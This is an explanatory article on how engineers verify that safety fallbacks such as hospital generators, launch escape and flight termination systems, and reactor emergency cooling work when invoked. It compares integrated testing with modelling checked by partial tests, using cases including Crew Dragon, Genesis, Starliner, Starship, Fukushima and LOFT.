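# Verifying that safety fallbacks work when invoked: integrated testing and simulation

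## What a safety fallback is and what it must do when invoked

A safety fallback is a mechanism that takes over, or brings a system to a safe condition, when the normal system fails or leaves its safe limits. Most fallbacks are idle for nearly all of their working lives. Examples include emergency cooling systems in nuclear reactors, standby generators in hospitals, launch escape systems that pull a crew capsule away from a failing rocket, and the arrangements by which an automated vehicle stops itself or returns control to a human driver.

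People notice defects in a machine they use every day, but a standby pump with a worn seal may show no sign of trouble for years, until someone needs it. NREL, the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, found that generators that also run for other services are more reliable than those used only as backup, and attributed the difference to more frequent operation. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, lists more than a dozen backups that failed when needed, in air traffic control, railways, stock exchanges and a nuclear plant. The list can't give a failure rate because it omits the backups that worked, but it shows how widely the problem occurs.

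A safety fallback does nothing until there is a demand, meaning an occasion that calls for it. This distinguishes it from prevention, such as trimming trees near power lines, which lowers the chance that the normal system fails at all. It also differs from redundancy that is always running. Both engines of an airliner run throughout the flight, so the crew learns at once if one stops. Standards for safety-related control systems make the same distinction between "demand mode" and "continuous mode". A dangerous failure of a continuous-mode function leads almost immediately to a hazardous event, whereas a failure of a demand-mode function can have no effect and stay hidden until the next demand.

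### The five steps

A fallback works only if five steps succeed. Something must detect the fault, and something must decide to act on it. Control must then pass from the normal system to the fallback. The fallback must perform the safe action and hold the safe condition for as long as the emergency lasts.

A hospital's emergency generator goes through all of these steps. According to BCEW's *Hospital Emergency Power Systems Guide*, a supplier's introduction to the equipment, an automatic transfer switch detects the loss of utility power, signals the generator to start and moves the emergency circuits over to it. The signal to start is the decision, and the transfer of control covers the engine's start and the movement of the switch. The safe action is supplying steady power to the emergency circuits, and the generator holds the safe condition by running until utility power has returned and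 stabilized. According to Caterpillar's *Emergency and Standby Power in Hospitals*, a manufacturer's guide to the electrical code, the most urgent loads must have power within 10 seconds of the interruption, with other equipment following at intervals.

Every step can fail in its own ways. The engine will not start during an outage if a technician has left the controls in manual mode. *How to Avoid Generator Failure in Hospitals*, from Healthcare Facilities Today, lists this first among its checks for a failure to start, followed by the batteries that crank the engine. Dead batteries are a leading reason for generator failure, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Five more reasons generators fail when you need them the most*. *Managing the Impact and Costs of Emergency Power*, from the engineering firm SSR, lists transfer switch failures among the faults that hospital tests reveal,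 along with faulty safety switches that shut the generator down.

Holding the safe condition is easy to overlook because the fallback already appears to have worked. During a wildfire, the emergency generator at Olive View hospital in Los Angeles County started and briefly restored the lights, then failed. Over the next three and a half hours, according to the Electricity Forum's *Hospital probes power failure in wildfire*, emergency room staff used hand-cranked ventilators, and ambulances took about two dozen ventilator patients, ten of them newborns, to other hospitals. The generator would have passed a test that ended when the lights came back on. Healthcare Facilities Today describes a milder failure at the end of the sequence, in which the generator works but the building is not transferred back to utility power, so the generator runs all weekend until it is short of fuel.

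### How likely the whole sequence is to work

If each of the five steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%. Engineers usually state the probability of failure on demand instead, which is the chance that the fallback fails when it is needed. In this example it is about 5%. For the whole sequence to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

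Marqusee, Ericson and Jenket (2020), in *Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability and Installation Energy Security*, apply the same multiplication to generators on US military bases. They write the probability that a generator is still supplying power t hours into an outage as

R(t) = A × (1 − F) × e^(−t/M)

where A is the probability that the generator is in service when the outage begins, F is the probability that it fails to start and take the load, and M is the mean running time before a failure. For well-maintained generators they estimate F at 0.13% and M at 1,662 hours. The first of these is a rough figure, since only 35 of the 239 machines in the data had a record of attempted starts. For a group of poorly maintained generators in Hong Kong, F was 1.65% and M was only 61 hours. The reliability of a poorly maintained generator therefore falls to about 80% within 12 hours, while a well-maintained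 one takes two weeks to fall that far.

A probability of failure on demand means little until someone has defined how long the fallback must keep working and what counts as a failure. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023), a review of emergency diesel generators at US nuclear plants, generally counts a slow start as a failure only if it takes more than 20 seconds. In a parallel reporting programme, most plant operators chose a stricter limit, typically under 10 seconds, so a 15-second start would usually count as a failure only under the operators' limit.

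Ma reproduces industry averages of about 2.2 generator failures per 1,000 attempts to start, 3.3 per 1,000 attempts to take the load and run for the first hour, and 1.2 per 1,000 running hours after that. The generators are also out of service for testing, maintenance or repair about 1.5% of the time. For an eight-hour run, these figures combine to a probability of failure on demand of about 2.9%, roughly half of it from time out of service. This covers only part of the path from fault to safe condition, because the component Ma studied does not include the sequencer, which connects the plant's loads to the generator one after another.

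### Why the steps are often not independent

Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the right answer only if the steps fail independently. The estimate can be too optimistic if the event that creates the demand also damages the fallback, because each step's 99% was measured on ordinary days. Dependence among the steps doesn't by itself have this effect. If the only failures came from a defect that disabled all five steps together in one demand out of a hundred, the sequence would succeed 99% of the time rather than the estimated 95%.

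A common-cause failure is a single event or defect that disables both the normal system and its fallback, or several fallbacks together. In May 2026, about three feet of water collected in the basement of Jefferson Methodist Hospital in Philadelphia, and the power went out. *Power outage forces evacuation, closure at Jefferson hospital*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites a police commander's account that the same water kept the backup generators from activating. Local media reported a burst pipe, while the hospital described an external water source, but either way one flood disabled both the normal power supply and its backup. The hospital, which had 120 patients at the time, had to evacuate.

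Hurricane Sandy had shown the same weakness in 2012 at New York hospitals that had prepared for floods. NYU Langone Medical Center and Bellevue Hospital Center both kept their generators on high floors, but CBS News, in *What caused generators to fail at NYC hospitals?*, reported that fuel pumps and tanks remained in basements a block from the East River. NYU had built a flood-resistant house for its pumps, but ProPublica's *NYU's Backup System Undone by Key Part in Flooded Basement* found that some of the circuits carrying power from the generators to the hospital were still exposed in the basement. Official US advice for hospitals, in ASPR TRACIE's *Utility Failure Tip Sheet*, now recommends placing both generators and transfer switches above ground level. Marqusee and colleagues leave floods and interruptions of the fuel supply out of their formula because both depend on the site. That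 is reasonable for a general model, but it omits the causes that made these hospitals' backup power fail.

A second fallback helps less than simple arithmetic suggests, for the same reason. Suppose that each of two generators fails on 5% of demands. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.25% of demands. If a fifth of each generator's failures come from a cause that strikes both, such as contaminated fuel from a shared tank, the figure rises to about 1.2%, nearly five times as high. The Communications of the ACM column describes a case from 1986, when a backhoe cut the single conduit carrying all seven trunk lines between New York and Boston for ARPANET, an early computer network. In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand requires engineers to demonstrate that a layer of protection has no potential for common-cause failure with any other layer before they call it independent.

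A system and its backup can share systematic faults as well as physical defects. Random faults come from wear and tear and appear at unpredictable times, while systematic faults, as the ILO Encyclopaedia describes them, come from errors in the specification and design of a system. Errors of assembly and configuration are also systematic. A systematic fault recurs whenever its triggering conditions occur; the international definition under *Random Failure* in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, gives it a probability of 1 under those conditions. An average failure rate from hundreds of machines is a fair guide to random faults but a poor guide to a wrong setting in one particular transfer switch. That switch will fail every time it is needed until someone corrects the setting, and so will a duplicate switch with the same setting. In November 2005 a software upgrade brought down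 a Japanese stock exchange, and the backup, which ran the same software, failed too. IEC (2010), part 6 of the international standard IEC 61508 on functional safety, includes a method for estimating the effect of common-cause failures, but only those related to hardware.

### The range of evidence

Evidence that a fallback will work ranges from desk calculations to records of real emergencies. The kinds of evidence differ in how many of the five steps physically take place and in representativeness, which is how closely the conditions match those of a real demand.

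| Kind of evidence | Real steps | Modelled, assumed or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | None | All five steps, as probabilities, often with independence assumed |
| Simulation | None, unless the actual control software runs inside it | The physical steps and the emergency itself |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Detection and decision, in the actual controller | The incoming signals; transfer, safe action and holding |
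| Partial test | Only the step or component under test | The remaining steps |
| Fault injection | Detection and decision; later steps too if the complete system is connected | The natural cause of the fault; any step not connected |
| Integrated test | All five, though often with a shortened hold | The surroundings of a real emergency, and often its full length |
| Real demand | All five, if the emergency calls for them | Nothing, but nobody chooses the conditions |

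Simulation means running a model in place of some or all of the real system. A simulated hospital can go through thousands of outages, including floods that no hospital would stage, but the model can show flood damage only to equipment that the modeller knew was in the basement. Engineers therefore validate the model by comparing its predictions with measurements to learn where they can trust it. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, they connect a real controller to a simulated plant. For example, a computer might send a hospital's own transfer-switch controller the voltages of a failing supply. The test would expose a wrong setting in the controller but not a fault in the generator's engine, which doesn't run during the test.

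Partial tests are the most common evidence that backup generators work. In Buildings' *Electrical Technology* (2002), a consultant says testing usually consists of a gentle factory run in front of a witness and a single start on site by a representative. The same article puts the failure rate of backup equipment at about 20%, mostly from breakdown on first use. It gives no source, and the figure is far above anything in the nuclear data, so it is best read as one practitioner's impression. Whatever the true failure rate, weekly starts without the building's load show little beyond the engine's ability to start.

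Even thorough ordinary testing can leave a fallback untested. Many computers contain a watchdog timer, a circuit that restarts the machine if a program stops responding. If the program never stops responding during testing, a watchdog that someone forgot to switch on looks the same as a working one. Testers can tell them apart through fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault to see whether the fallback responds. In this case, they kill the program and check whether the machine restarts.

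An integrated test invokes the fallback in the complete system, from detection of the fault to the safe condition. A hospital does this when it cuts its own utility supply and runs the wards on its generator. This exercises all five steps, but the basement is dry and the staff know when the test will happen. After Hurricane Sandy, an NYU spokeswoman said that the hospital's generators complied with all regulations and that staff tested them "all the time", according to ProPublica's *Why Do Hospitals' Generators Keep Failing?* Those statements could both be true even if the distribution circuits could not survive a flood. Officials were also falsely reassured as Sandy approached because Hurricane Irene had flooded nothing at the hospital the year before.

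Real demands are the most representative evidence, but also the scarcest. Tests account for over 95% of the demands in Ma's data, so Ma checked whether they predict performance in an emergency. For this, Ma used the unplanned demands from 2003 to 2022 in which a plant's electrical supply had lost voltage, leaving out those in which the generator started but had no load to carry. Across 95 plants, the generators had no failures in 597 starts, against 1.3 predicted from industry averages. They failed once in 347 attempts to take the load, against 1.1 predicted, and four times in 5,346 further hours of running, against 6.3 predicted. The test record therefore predicted real performance reasonably well for these generators, which are closely regulated and frequently tested. With so few failures, however, the comparison could have revealed only a large discrepancy, and most fallbacks will never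 accumulate as much experience as two decades of operation across an industry.

Engineers disagree about how to make up for that scarcity. Some think only a test of the whole system under realistic conditions can show that a fallback works, because the defects that matter lie in the connections between parts and in circumstances nobody thought to model. Others think such tests are too few, too costly and sometimes too dangerous to cover the range of possible emergencies, so confidence has to come from models checked against the results of partial tests. A third group is most concerned that a fallback may decay after installation or no longer match the system around it, so its owners can rely on it only if they keep exercising it throughout its service life.

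## The case for testing the whole system under realistic conditions

NASA engineers use the phrase "test as you fly" for testing a spacecraft in its mission configuration and, as far as possible, under mission conditions. For a safety fallback, this means an integrated test under conditions close to those of a real emergency. Supporters accept that component tests and simulations find many defects, but argue that a fallback can pass both and still contain a defect that only a full invocation will reveal.

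The argument has three premises. Fallbacks often fail at interfaces, where one component or one team's work meets another's. A model contains only the interactions its builders thought of. People who design partial tests tend to share the system designers' assumptions, so their tests have the same blind spots. If these premises are true, simulations and partial tests will miss an unsuspected defect at an interface, and the system's owners will discover it either in an integrated test or in an emergency.

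Failures at interfaces are common, but not all failures occur there. The exposed circuits at NYU's hospital during Hurricane Sandy were an interface failure, whereas a dead battery is an ordinary component fault that a test of the battery will find. The case for testing the whole system depends only on some serious defects lying at interfaces, and the cases below support that.

The premise about models is too strong. It holds for any interaction that a modeller has to write in. A chemical reaction, for example, can't occur in a simulation whose equations leave it out. But some interactions emerge when the parts of a model run together. A simulation that contains the real flight software and an accurate copy of the rocket's signals can produce a conflict between the two that nobody foresaw.

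*Lost in Translation* (Young and Novack, 2017), a presentation by two safety engineers working for NASA, quantifies the benefit of integrated testing. It starts with a human error that has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and adds an integrated test that misses such an error 1 time in 100, which reduces the risk to 1 in 100,000. This hundredfold improvement comes entirely from the assumed quality of the test. If the test missed 1 error in 10, the risk would fall only to 1 in 10,000. A component test that caught 99 errors in 100 would reduce the risk as much as the original integrated test. The calculation therefore shows the value of a good check, but not whether the check has to involve the whole system.

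### The Crew Dragon explosion

The best evidence for testing the whole system comes from a launch escape system. SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule has eight engines, called SuperDracos, that push it away from a failing rocket. On 20 April 2019, the company set out to fire them on a test stand at Cape Canaveral. The capsule had flown to the International Space Station without a crew the month before, and SpaceX was preparing it for an in-flight abort test, in which it would escape from a rocket about a minute after liftoff. According to NASA, the company had tested the SuperDracos hundreds of times during development. One purpose of the April test was to see how they performed as part of the integrated system.

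The engines burn hydrazine with an oxidizer, nitrogen tetroxide. In an emergency they need both almost instantly, so valves open very quickly to let in high-pressure helium. The helium forces the propellants into the engines at up to 2,400 pounds per square inch, about 165 times atmospheric pressure. Check valves, which allow flow in only one direction, were supposed to keep the propellants out of the helium lines.

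Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX points to leaky valve as culprit in Crew Dragon test accident* describes the investigation's preliminary findings. While workers were preparing the capsule on the ground, a check valve leaked some oxidizer, perhaps a cupful, into the helium tubes. On the day of the test, the capsule's smaller manoeuvring thrusters fired normally, and the escape system then began to pressurize. About 100 milliseconds before the system's SuperDraco engines were due to ignite, the helium drove the leaked oxidizer back into the check valve with enough force to destroy it. The valve's titanium ignited in the high-pressure oxidizer and the capsule exploded, injuring no one.

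Engineers had used titanium on spacecraft for decades and did not expect it to react so violently under these conditions. Hans Koenigsmann, the SpaceX vice president who presented the findings, called the result surprising. SpaceX confirmed the explanation by driving oxidizer into titanium parts at its test site in Texas. It then replaced four check valves with burst disks, which seal the line completely until high pressure breaks them open.

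SpacePolicyOnline's *Check Valve Failure Caused SpaceX Anomaly* notes that the SuperDracos survived the explosion intact. The hundreds of earlier tests had apparently represented the engines accurately but revealed no problem in the plumbing that fed them. A simulation would not have helped either, because its designers would not have included a reaction that nobody expected.

This case is limited as evidence in two ways. SpaceX was fortunate that the valve leaked before this test. If it had sealed properly, the engines might have fired normally and the design would have gone forward with the defect. A prototype capsule had completed an escape from the launch pad in 2015 without such an explosion, although its plumbing may have been different. The 2019 test also left out the earlier steps of the fallback, which are detecting a failing rocket and deciding to abort. The realistic part was the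 hardware, a complete capsule that had already been to space and back, with its own tanks and pipes.

### Genesis and Starliner

The Genesis capsule's parachute and the Starliner spacecraft's first engine burn are normal functions that a mission needs once, not safety fallbacks. They are relevant because, like fallbacks, they have no routine use in which anyone could notice a defect.

Genesis collected particles of the solar wind and returned them to Earth in September 2004. Its capsule carried sensors called G-switches, each containing a small mass and a spring. As the atmosphere slowed the capsule, the mass was supposed to compress the spring and close a circuit, starting the timer that would release the parachutes. NASA's *Genesis Mishap Investigation Board Report* found that the design drawings showed the sensors upside down. Workers installed them as drawn, so the masses could not compress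 the springs, the timer never started, and the capsule hit the Utah desert at 311 km/h. The capsule carried two copies of the unit containing the sensors, but both followed the same drawings and had the same systematic fault. Scientists still expected to meet most of the mission's goals with the surviving samples.

The project had planned to check the direction of the sensors by spinning the unit in a centrifuge, which imitates the force of deceleration. It cancelled this test and instead had an electrical engineer compare the drawings with those of Stardust, an earlier capsule whose sensors had passed a centrifuge test. He lacked the background to review complex mechanical drawings and missed the inversion. A separate "unit test" remained in the plan, and managers believed it would also check the orientation, but it checked only that the circuit could carry current. Their only notice of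 the change was one cryptic line in the slides for two review meetings, and no one could recall discussing it.

Genesis strongly supports the premise about shared blind spots. The installation matched the drawings and the circuit carried current, so both checks could pass with a sensor upside down. Two engineers also cross-checked an analysis that was supposed to verify the parachute release, and neither noticed that it only discussed what the design was meant to do. The investigators also blamed a widespread belief that designs inherited from earlier missions needed less scrutiny. ASK Magazine (2013), a NASA publication, quotes a warning against this argument on the grounds that the agency hardly ever builds the same thing twice. The Genesis designers had moved the sensors from one circuit card to another, so the part that people trusted as proven was in a new position.

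The investigators listed a failure to "test as you fly" among the root causes, but the test that the project cancelled would have covered only part of the system. A centrifuge test needs only the avionics unit, not a capsule, a parachute or a fall through the atmosphere. The most direct lesson is that a test should supply the physical input the component will receive in use, which is a weaker requirement than testing the whole system.

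Orientation errors are a recurring problem. Young and Novack list nine cases in which a sensor or control worked in the wrong direction or had its connections swapped. Engineers found three before flight. On the Delta Clipper, an experimental rocket, they found a sign error in the control software when they hung the vehicle like a pendulum and let its control system respond to the motion. On the Apollo lunar module, the descent engine swivelled the wrong way because both the interface document and the simulator models were wrong. The other six errors reached flight. Engineers recovered two satellites by changing their software after launch, and the Galileo probe completed its mission despite opening its parachute at the wrong altitude. The Genesis capsule, a satellite called TERRIERS and a Russian Proton rocket were lost.

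From this list, Young and Novack derive a rate of more than 1 known error per 125 US launches, based on eight cases since 1986. Only seven of their US cases are that recent, because the Apollo error dates from about 1968. More importantly, they don't count errors that component tests caught. Their list shows that design teams repeatedly miss this kind of error and that tests of complete vehicles have caught some of them, but it can't show that those tests catch more than other tests do.

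Boeing's Starliner, another crew capsule, had a timing fault on its first flight, which carried no crew, in December 2019. It set its mission clock from its launch rocket, but according to NASA it did so before the final part of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct time. The clock was about 11 hours off, judging by Burghardt's account in *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation*. The capsule therefore missed the engine firing, due 31 minutes into the flight, that should have put it into orbit. After a delay caused by a separate communications fault, controllers commanded it into a stable orbit, but it no longer had enough fuel to reach the space station.

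Boeing had tested the software in segments but had not run an end-to-end test before the flight. The final review by NASA and Boeing produced 80 recommendations. Of these, 21 concerned testing and simulation, including an end-to-end test before every future flight, and 35 concerned processes and operations. NASA's manager for the programme said the agency had overseen Boeing's software too lightly, perhaps because it was more familiar with Boeing's methods than with SpaceX's. As with Genesis, familiarity seems to have reduced scrutiny.

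The Starliner case supports integrated testing more clearly than it supports physically realistic testing. NASA called for end-to-end tests using emulators (stand-ins for the flight hardware) accurate enough to uncover problems. A full run of the software against an accurate emulator of the rocket's clock would probably have exposed the timing error before launch. Ordinary code review also worked once engineers had a reason to look. After the clock failed, they checked the rest of the code while the capsule was still in orbit and found a second error, which could have made the discarded service module collide with the crew capsule. They corrected it before the two separated.

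### Two real demands

SpaceX launched its Starship rocket for the first time on 20 April 2023. The rocket carried a flight termination system, which destroys an off-course vehicle before it can reach people on the ground. When Starship left its planned path, the onboard computer detected the deviation and issued the destruct command. The rocket broke up "after an unexpected delay", according to the FAA (2023), the US regulator that licenses launches. SpaceX said the system had been commanded on both the booster and the ship, CBS News reported.

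A working system causes an almost immediate explosion. The FAA does not say how long the delay lasted, and other accounts vary. Jonathan O'Callaghan, writing in Aerospace America, puts it at 40 seconds. An engineer who studied the video frame by frame told him that gas was venting from the rocket just after three minutes into flight, possibly because the charges had fired. The Planetary Society's *SpaceX's Starship test flight succeeds despite not reaching orbit* places the break-up at the four-minute mark, which would make the delay closer to a minute.

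Detection, decision and command all worked, and SpaceX said every detonator fired as expected. The safe action failed because the explosion did not break the tanks quickly enough. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said the system needed a much longer detonating cord, and that the thicker air at lower altitude probably helped tear the rocket apart. Tests of the computer, the command path and the detonators could all have succeeded on this rocket, because the defect was that the charge was poorly matched to an unusually large vehicle. The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico. If the same thing had happened just after liftoff, a largely intact rocket could have reached the thousands of spectators nearby.

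It is harder to say what testing SpaceX should have done. O'Callaghan found no official public account of how the system was meant to work or exactly why it failed, so nobody outside the company and its regulators can judge the tests it ran beforehand. The 63 corrective actions that followed the flight included more analysis and more testing of safety-critical parts such as the destruct system, and the FAA accepted both as part of the remedy.

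The isolation condenser at Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant is a more complicated case, because it worked and then failed within an hour. An isolation condenser cools a reactor cut off from its turbine. Steam from the reactor flows through pipes in a tank of water, condenses, and returns to the reactor. On 11 March 2011, six minutes after the earthquake, high pressure in the reactor automatically started both condensers. The operators stopped them after 11 minutes, because they judged the reactor would otherwise cool faster than the permitted 55°C per hour. They then ran one condenser in short spells to keep the pressure steady. A Japanese government inquiry, in *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, concluded from the plant's records that it was working normally throughout this period.

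At about 15:37, the tsunami then flooded the plant's power supplies. Each condenser had a circuit that would close its valves if a pipe broke, to keep radioactive steam from escaping. The designers had made this circuit fail safe, so a loss of power would also close the valves. When the seawater cut the power, the circuit signaled the valves to close, shutting off the cooling. The motors that moved the valves were losing power at about the same time, so some valves closed fully and others probably stopped partway. Every part may have worked as designed, but the protection against a broken pipe had disabled the protection against overheating.

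The operators did not realize this for more than two and a half hours. Their control panel was dark, and they could not remember whether they had left the last valve open or closed. Their emergency procedures were written for working instruments and did not cover accidents caused by earthquakes or tsunamis. The inquiry found that no one on the shift had seen the condenser operate before that day or had the training to respond appropriately. Senior colleagues had told some of them that steam roars out of two vents in the building's wall when the condenser is working. When the operators eventually went outside to look for steam, they stood where they could not see the vents.

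At 18:18 some indicator lights came back on and showed two valves closed. The operators worked out that the fail-safe circuit had probably closed them, and opened both. They saw only a little steam, thought the tank might be running dry, and closed one of the valves again after seven minutes. The tank was still about 65% full when the plant's owner inspected it in October. Meanwhile, managers in the emergency centre continued to believe the condenser was working and worried more about Unit 2.

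A better understanding of the condenser might not have saved the reactor. TEPCO (2011), the owner's response to a newspaper article, quotes an analysis by the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization which concluded that Unit 1 would not have melted down if the condenser had been running within an hour of the tsunami. But the inquiry points out that the valves inside the containment had motors that ran on AC power, which had been lost. The operators could not have opened them from the control room, however quickly they had understood the problem.

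Fukushima is much stronger evidence for testing under realistic conditions than for full invocation alone. At 14:52 the condenser started automatically and cooled the reactor, passing the most complete test possible, a real demand. An integrated test during an ordinary shutdown would have given the same reassuring result. To expose the problem, testers would also have had to cut the AC and DC power and include operators who could not see their instruments.

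### Which faults needed a test of the whole system

One objection is that these cases were all chosen in hindsight. Investigators write hundreds of pages about a capsule that crashes, but people rarely write about the many systems for which component tests and simulations were enough. The missing test also looks obvious once everyone knows the fault. Some successes are documented, however. The nuclear plant generators that Ma studied did about as well in real emergencies as expected from their test record. O'Callaghan lists three earlier flights, in 1998, 2011 and 2017, in which officials used a destruct system without any reported delay. He also spoke to a professor of launch vehicle design who said he had never seen a delay as long as Starship's.

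This objection defeats any claim about how often integrated tests are necessary. It is weaker against the claim that they are sometimes necessary, since one good example is enough to show that. The cases are therefore most useful for the narrower question of whether a better partial test would have found each fault, and what the test's designers would have needed to know to think of it.

| Case | Fault | Partial test that could have found it | What the testers needed to know |
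|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | Sensors upside down | Spinning the avionics unit in a centrifuge | That direction mattered; the project had planned this test |
| Starliner, 2019 | Clock set too early in the countdown | Running the software through the whole countdown with an accurate emulator of the rocket | That the rocket's clock changes during the countdown |
| Starship | Charges too weak to break up the rocket quickly | Firing the charges on a full-size, pressurized tank | That a much larger rocket might be harder to destroy |
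| Fukushima Unit 1 | Loss of power closed the cooling valves | Cutting power to the pipe-break circuit while the reactor was shut down | That all power could fail at once; the valves' response was part of the design |
| Crew Dragon | Leaked oxidizer ignited a titanium valve | Driving oxidizer into the valve at high speed on a test bench | That the leak could occur and that titanium could react this way |

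The Genesis project had planned the centrifuge test, and SpaceX ran a version of the bench test after the explosion. The other three tests are hypothetical, and the one for Starship is the least certain because so little about the failure is public. But a partial test could plausibly have found every fault in the table, and in four of the five cases engineers could have designed it from facts they already had. Only the Crew Dragon test depended on knowledge that nobody had before the capsule exploded. The strong claim, that only a full invocation can expose what other methods miss, therefore has clear support from just one of the five cases, even though these cases favour that view.

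A more modest argument for integrated testing still holds: an integrated test is easier to plan than the right partial test. The planner must specify the emergency and the safe outcome, but need not guess which connection is faulty. The engineers in the other four cases could have known enough to design the right partial test, but they did not run it, and no general rule would have identified which of thousands of possible partial tests they were missing. The SpaceX team found its defect through an integrated test without having suspected the check valve.

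This advantage disappears if the test differs from the real emergency in a way that matters. The Genesis team could have tested the parachutes by dropping a complete capsule from an aircraft, but this might have missed the upside-down sensors. The cancelled centrifuge test was to be at 3 g, three times normal gravity, whereas air resistance on a capsule dropped from rest never rises much above 1 g, because by then it balances the capsule's weight and the capsule stops speeding up. If the sensors needed something close to 3 g, they would not have triggered even when correctly installed. The testers would have had to start the timer some other way, such as by radio command, and the parachutes would then have opened even with the sensors upside down. For this fault, spinning a single box of electronics in a centrifuge would have come closer to the real conditions than dropping the whole capsule.

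## The case for modelling and simulation checked by partial tests

The Genesis project cancelled a centrifuge test that would have checked one physical effect on one box of electronics. Engineers who favour modelling build whole programmes from such narrow tests and use a computer model to connect the results. Nuclear safety analysis is the most developed example, because engineers would not deliberately break the main coolant pipe of a working power station to test its emergency cooling.

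The case for modelling starts with the fact that some demands are impossible to stage in a working plant. A model can also cover thousands of scenarios, while a test covers only one. Ten break sizes at ten locations, with five starting power levels and four combinations of working pumps, make 2,000 cases. Engineers can also check a model piece by piece, using experiments small enough to be safe. Supporters conclude that a validated model is better evidence than a single demonstration. US nuclear rules allow designers to demonstrate safety features partly by analysis, and Boeing relied on analysis for launch aborts in flight.

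The points about staging and coverage are hard to dispute. The case is weaker on whether separate partial tests are enough to validate the whole model. A model can predict each phenomenon correctly in isolation but still be wrong about how they interact, so the nuclear method also includes tests of the whole cooling loop at reduced size.

### From a broken pipe to a predicted temperature

In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type, pumps circulate water through the core at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps it liquid at around 300°C. If a large pipe breaks, the pressure collapses and much of the water flashes to steam and rushes out. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing decay heat. The emergency core cooling system must then refill the reactor vessel before the cladding, the metal tubing around the fuel, gets too hot. The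 US licensing limit is 1,204°C, so analysts most want to predict the peak cladding temperature.

They begin by ranking the phenomena that could affect that temperature. These might include the rate of flow out of the break, the heat stored in the fuel, the behaviour of the pumps, and the tendency of rising steam to hold back the emergency water. They use the ranking, which depends on expert judgement, to decide where to focus their effort.

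Experimenters then study the important phenomena separately. They might blow steam past electrically heated rods to measure how fast the steam removes heat, or discharge hot pressurized water through a nozzle to measure the flow. These tests supply coefficients for the model's equations and show the range of conditions over which the equations hold.

The next tests use a scaled-down version of the whole loop, with a vessel, pumps, pipes and a simulated break. Analysts predict the result beforehand, because if they already knew it, they could adjust the model until it fit. They then compare the prediction with the measurements.

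The analysts use the differences between prediction and measurement to help decide how uncertain each model input is. They then calculate the full-size plant's response many times, commonly 59, drawing each uncertain input at random from its range. The chance that all 59 results fall below the 95th percentile of the model's possible results is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, so the analysts can be about 95% confident that the hottest run is at least as hot as 95% of the results the model could produce. This confidence covers only the uncertainties included in the model, so a phenomenon left out of the original ranking will be missing from all 59 runs.

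An international programme called BEMUSE worked through the last steps. Its participants first analysed the uncertainty in calculations of a real experiment, test L2-5 at the LOFT facility in Idaho. Between 2006 and 2009, thirteen participants from ten countries repeated the analysis for a simulated large pipe break at Zion 1, a commercial reactor in Illinois.

### Why a small loop can mislead

A scaled loop can't reproduce every feature of a reactor at once. For example, a cylindrical vessel with diameter d and height h has a side wall of area πdh and a volume of πd²h/4, so it has 4/d units of wall area per unit of volume. A vessel 4 m across therefore has 1 m² of side wall per cubic metre of volume, while a model 40 cm across has 10 m², whatever their heights.

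The steel is still at about 300°C when the emergency water arrives. At the reduced pressure, the hot wall boils some of the water, and the steam pushes back against the rest. Each litre of water in the small vessel touches ten times as much hot wall as it would in a full-size one, so the small vessel exaggerates the effect.

Correcting one distortion often creates or worsens another. If designers keep the test loop at full height, a column of water in it exerts the same pressure as in the reactor, which matters because that pressure drives water into the core. But the vessel is then unusually tall and thin. If they shrink the height by a factor of ten as well, the pressure from the column also falls by a factor of ten, and the excess wall area remains. Analysts therefore use the loop to check a computer model whose equations include the wall effect, then run that model with the reactor's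 dimensions. They don't treat the loop's temperature as a forecast for the reactor.

### Semiscale and LOFT

In early 1971, experimenters at the National Reactor Testing Station in Idaho ran tests on a small loop called Semiscale, which had a nine-inch, electrically heated core. They let the hot water escape through a simulated break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure in the vessel blocked the coolant's path, and about 90% of it flowed out of the break without reaching the core.

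The result surprised the investigators and raised doubts about the emergency cooling of commercial reactors. The dispute was over how much one could learn about a large plant from a small loop. The Semiscale project had warned that its loop differed too much from a reactor for any direct extrapolation to be valid, and that it intended the tests only for developing and evaluating methods of analysis.

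That warning is a good answer to anyone who claimed the tests had shown that reactors would melt, but it doesn't defend the models, because the tests were meant to check them and the result was unexpected. The US Atomic Energy Commission held a two-year public hearing on emergency cooling systems and announced new performance requirements for them in December 1973.

Semiscale was a success for partial testing in that it cheaply exposed a possible failure before any power reactor had suffered the accident. But it couldn't show how much of the coolant loss was due to the loop's small size. Engineers needed a larger experiment with a nuclear core to determine that.

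LOFT (Loss-of-Fluid Test) was a 50 MW reactor designed for such experiments, with about a sixtieth of the thermal power of a large commercial plant. The first nuclear test, L2-2, ran at up to 26.2 kW per metre of fuel rod, and L2-3 raised this to 39.4 kW. The main pumps kept running in both tests. Early in each simulated accident, water returned to the core and briefly rewetted the hot rods, which limited their peak temperature.

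*Posttest Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiment L2-3* describes rewetting across the whole core that the pre-test calculations had not predicted. For L2-2, the model had probably overestimated the flow out of the broken pipe, which gave the wrong flow through the core and made the calculated fuel temperatures too high. After L2-3, analysts produced a new calculation that followed the measured trend. This helped explain the discrepancy, but it was weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, because the analysts already knew the test results.

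The error that LOFT revealed was on the safe side. A further analysis indicated that the same rewetting would probably occur in a large commercial reactor, so the calculations used for safety analysis were more pessimistic than people had thought. But the earlier surprise from Semiscale was unwelcome, so engineers can't assume that whatever a model leaves out will make the real plant safer.

Test L2-5 was harsher. The experimenters stopped the main pumps within a second of the break and delayed the emergency injection, as if the site had also lost power. The cladding reached 805 ± 13°C, about 400 degrees below the licensing limit, before the emergency water covered the core again and cooled it. The investigators found no ruptured fuel rods, although they could not rule out some deformation of the cladding. They concluded from this test and separate experiments that the temperature sensors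 attached to the outside of the rods had only a minor effect on the cooling.

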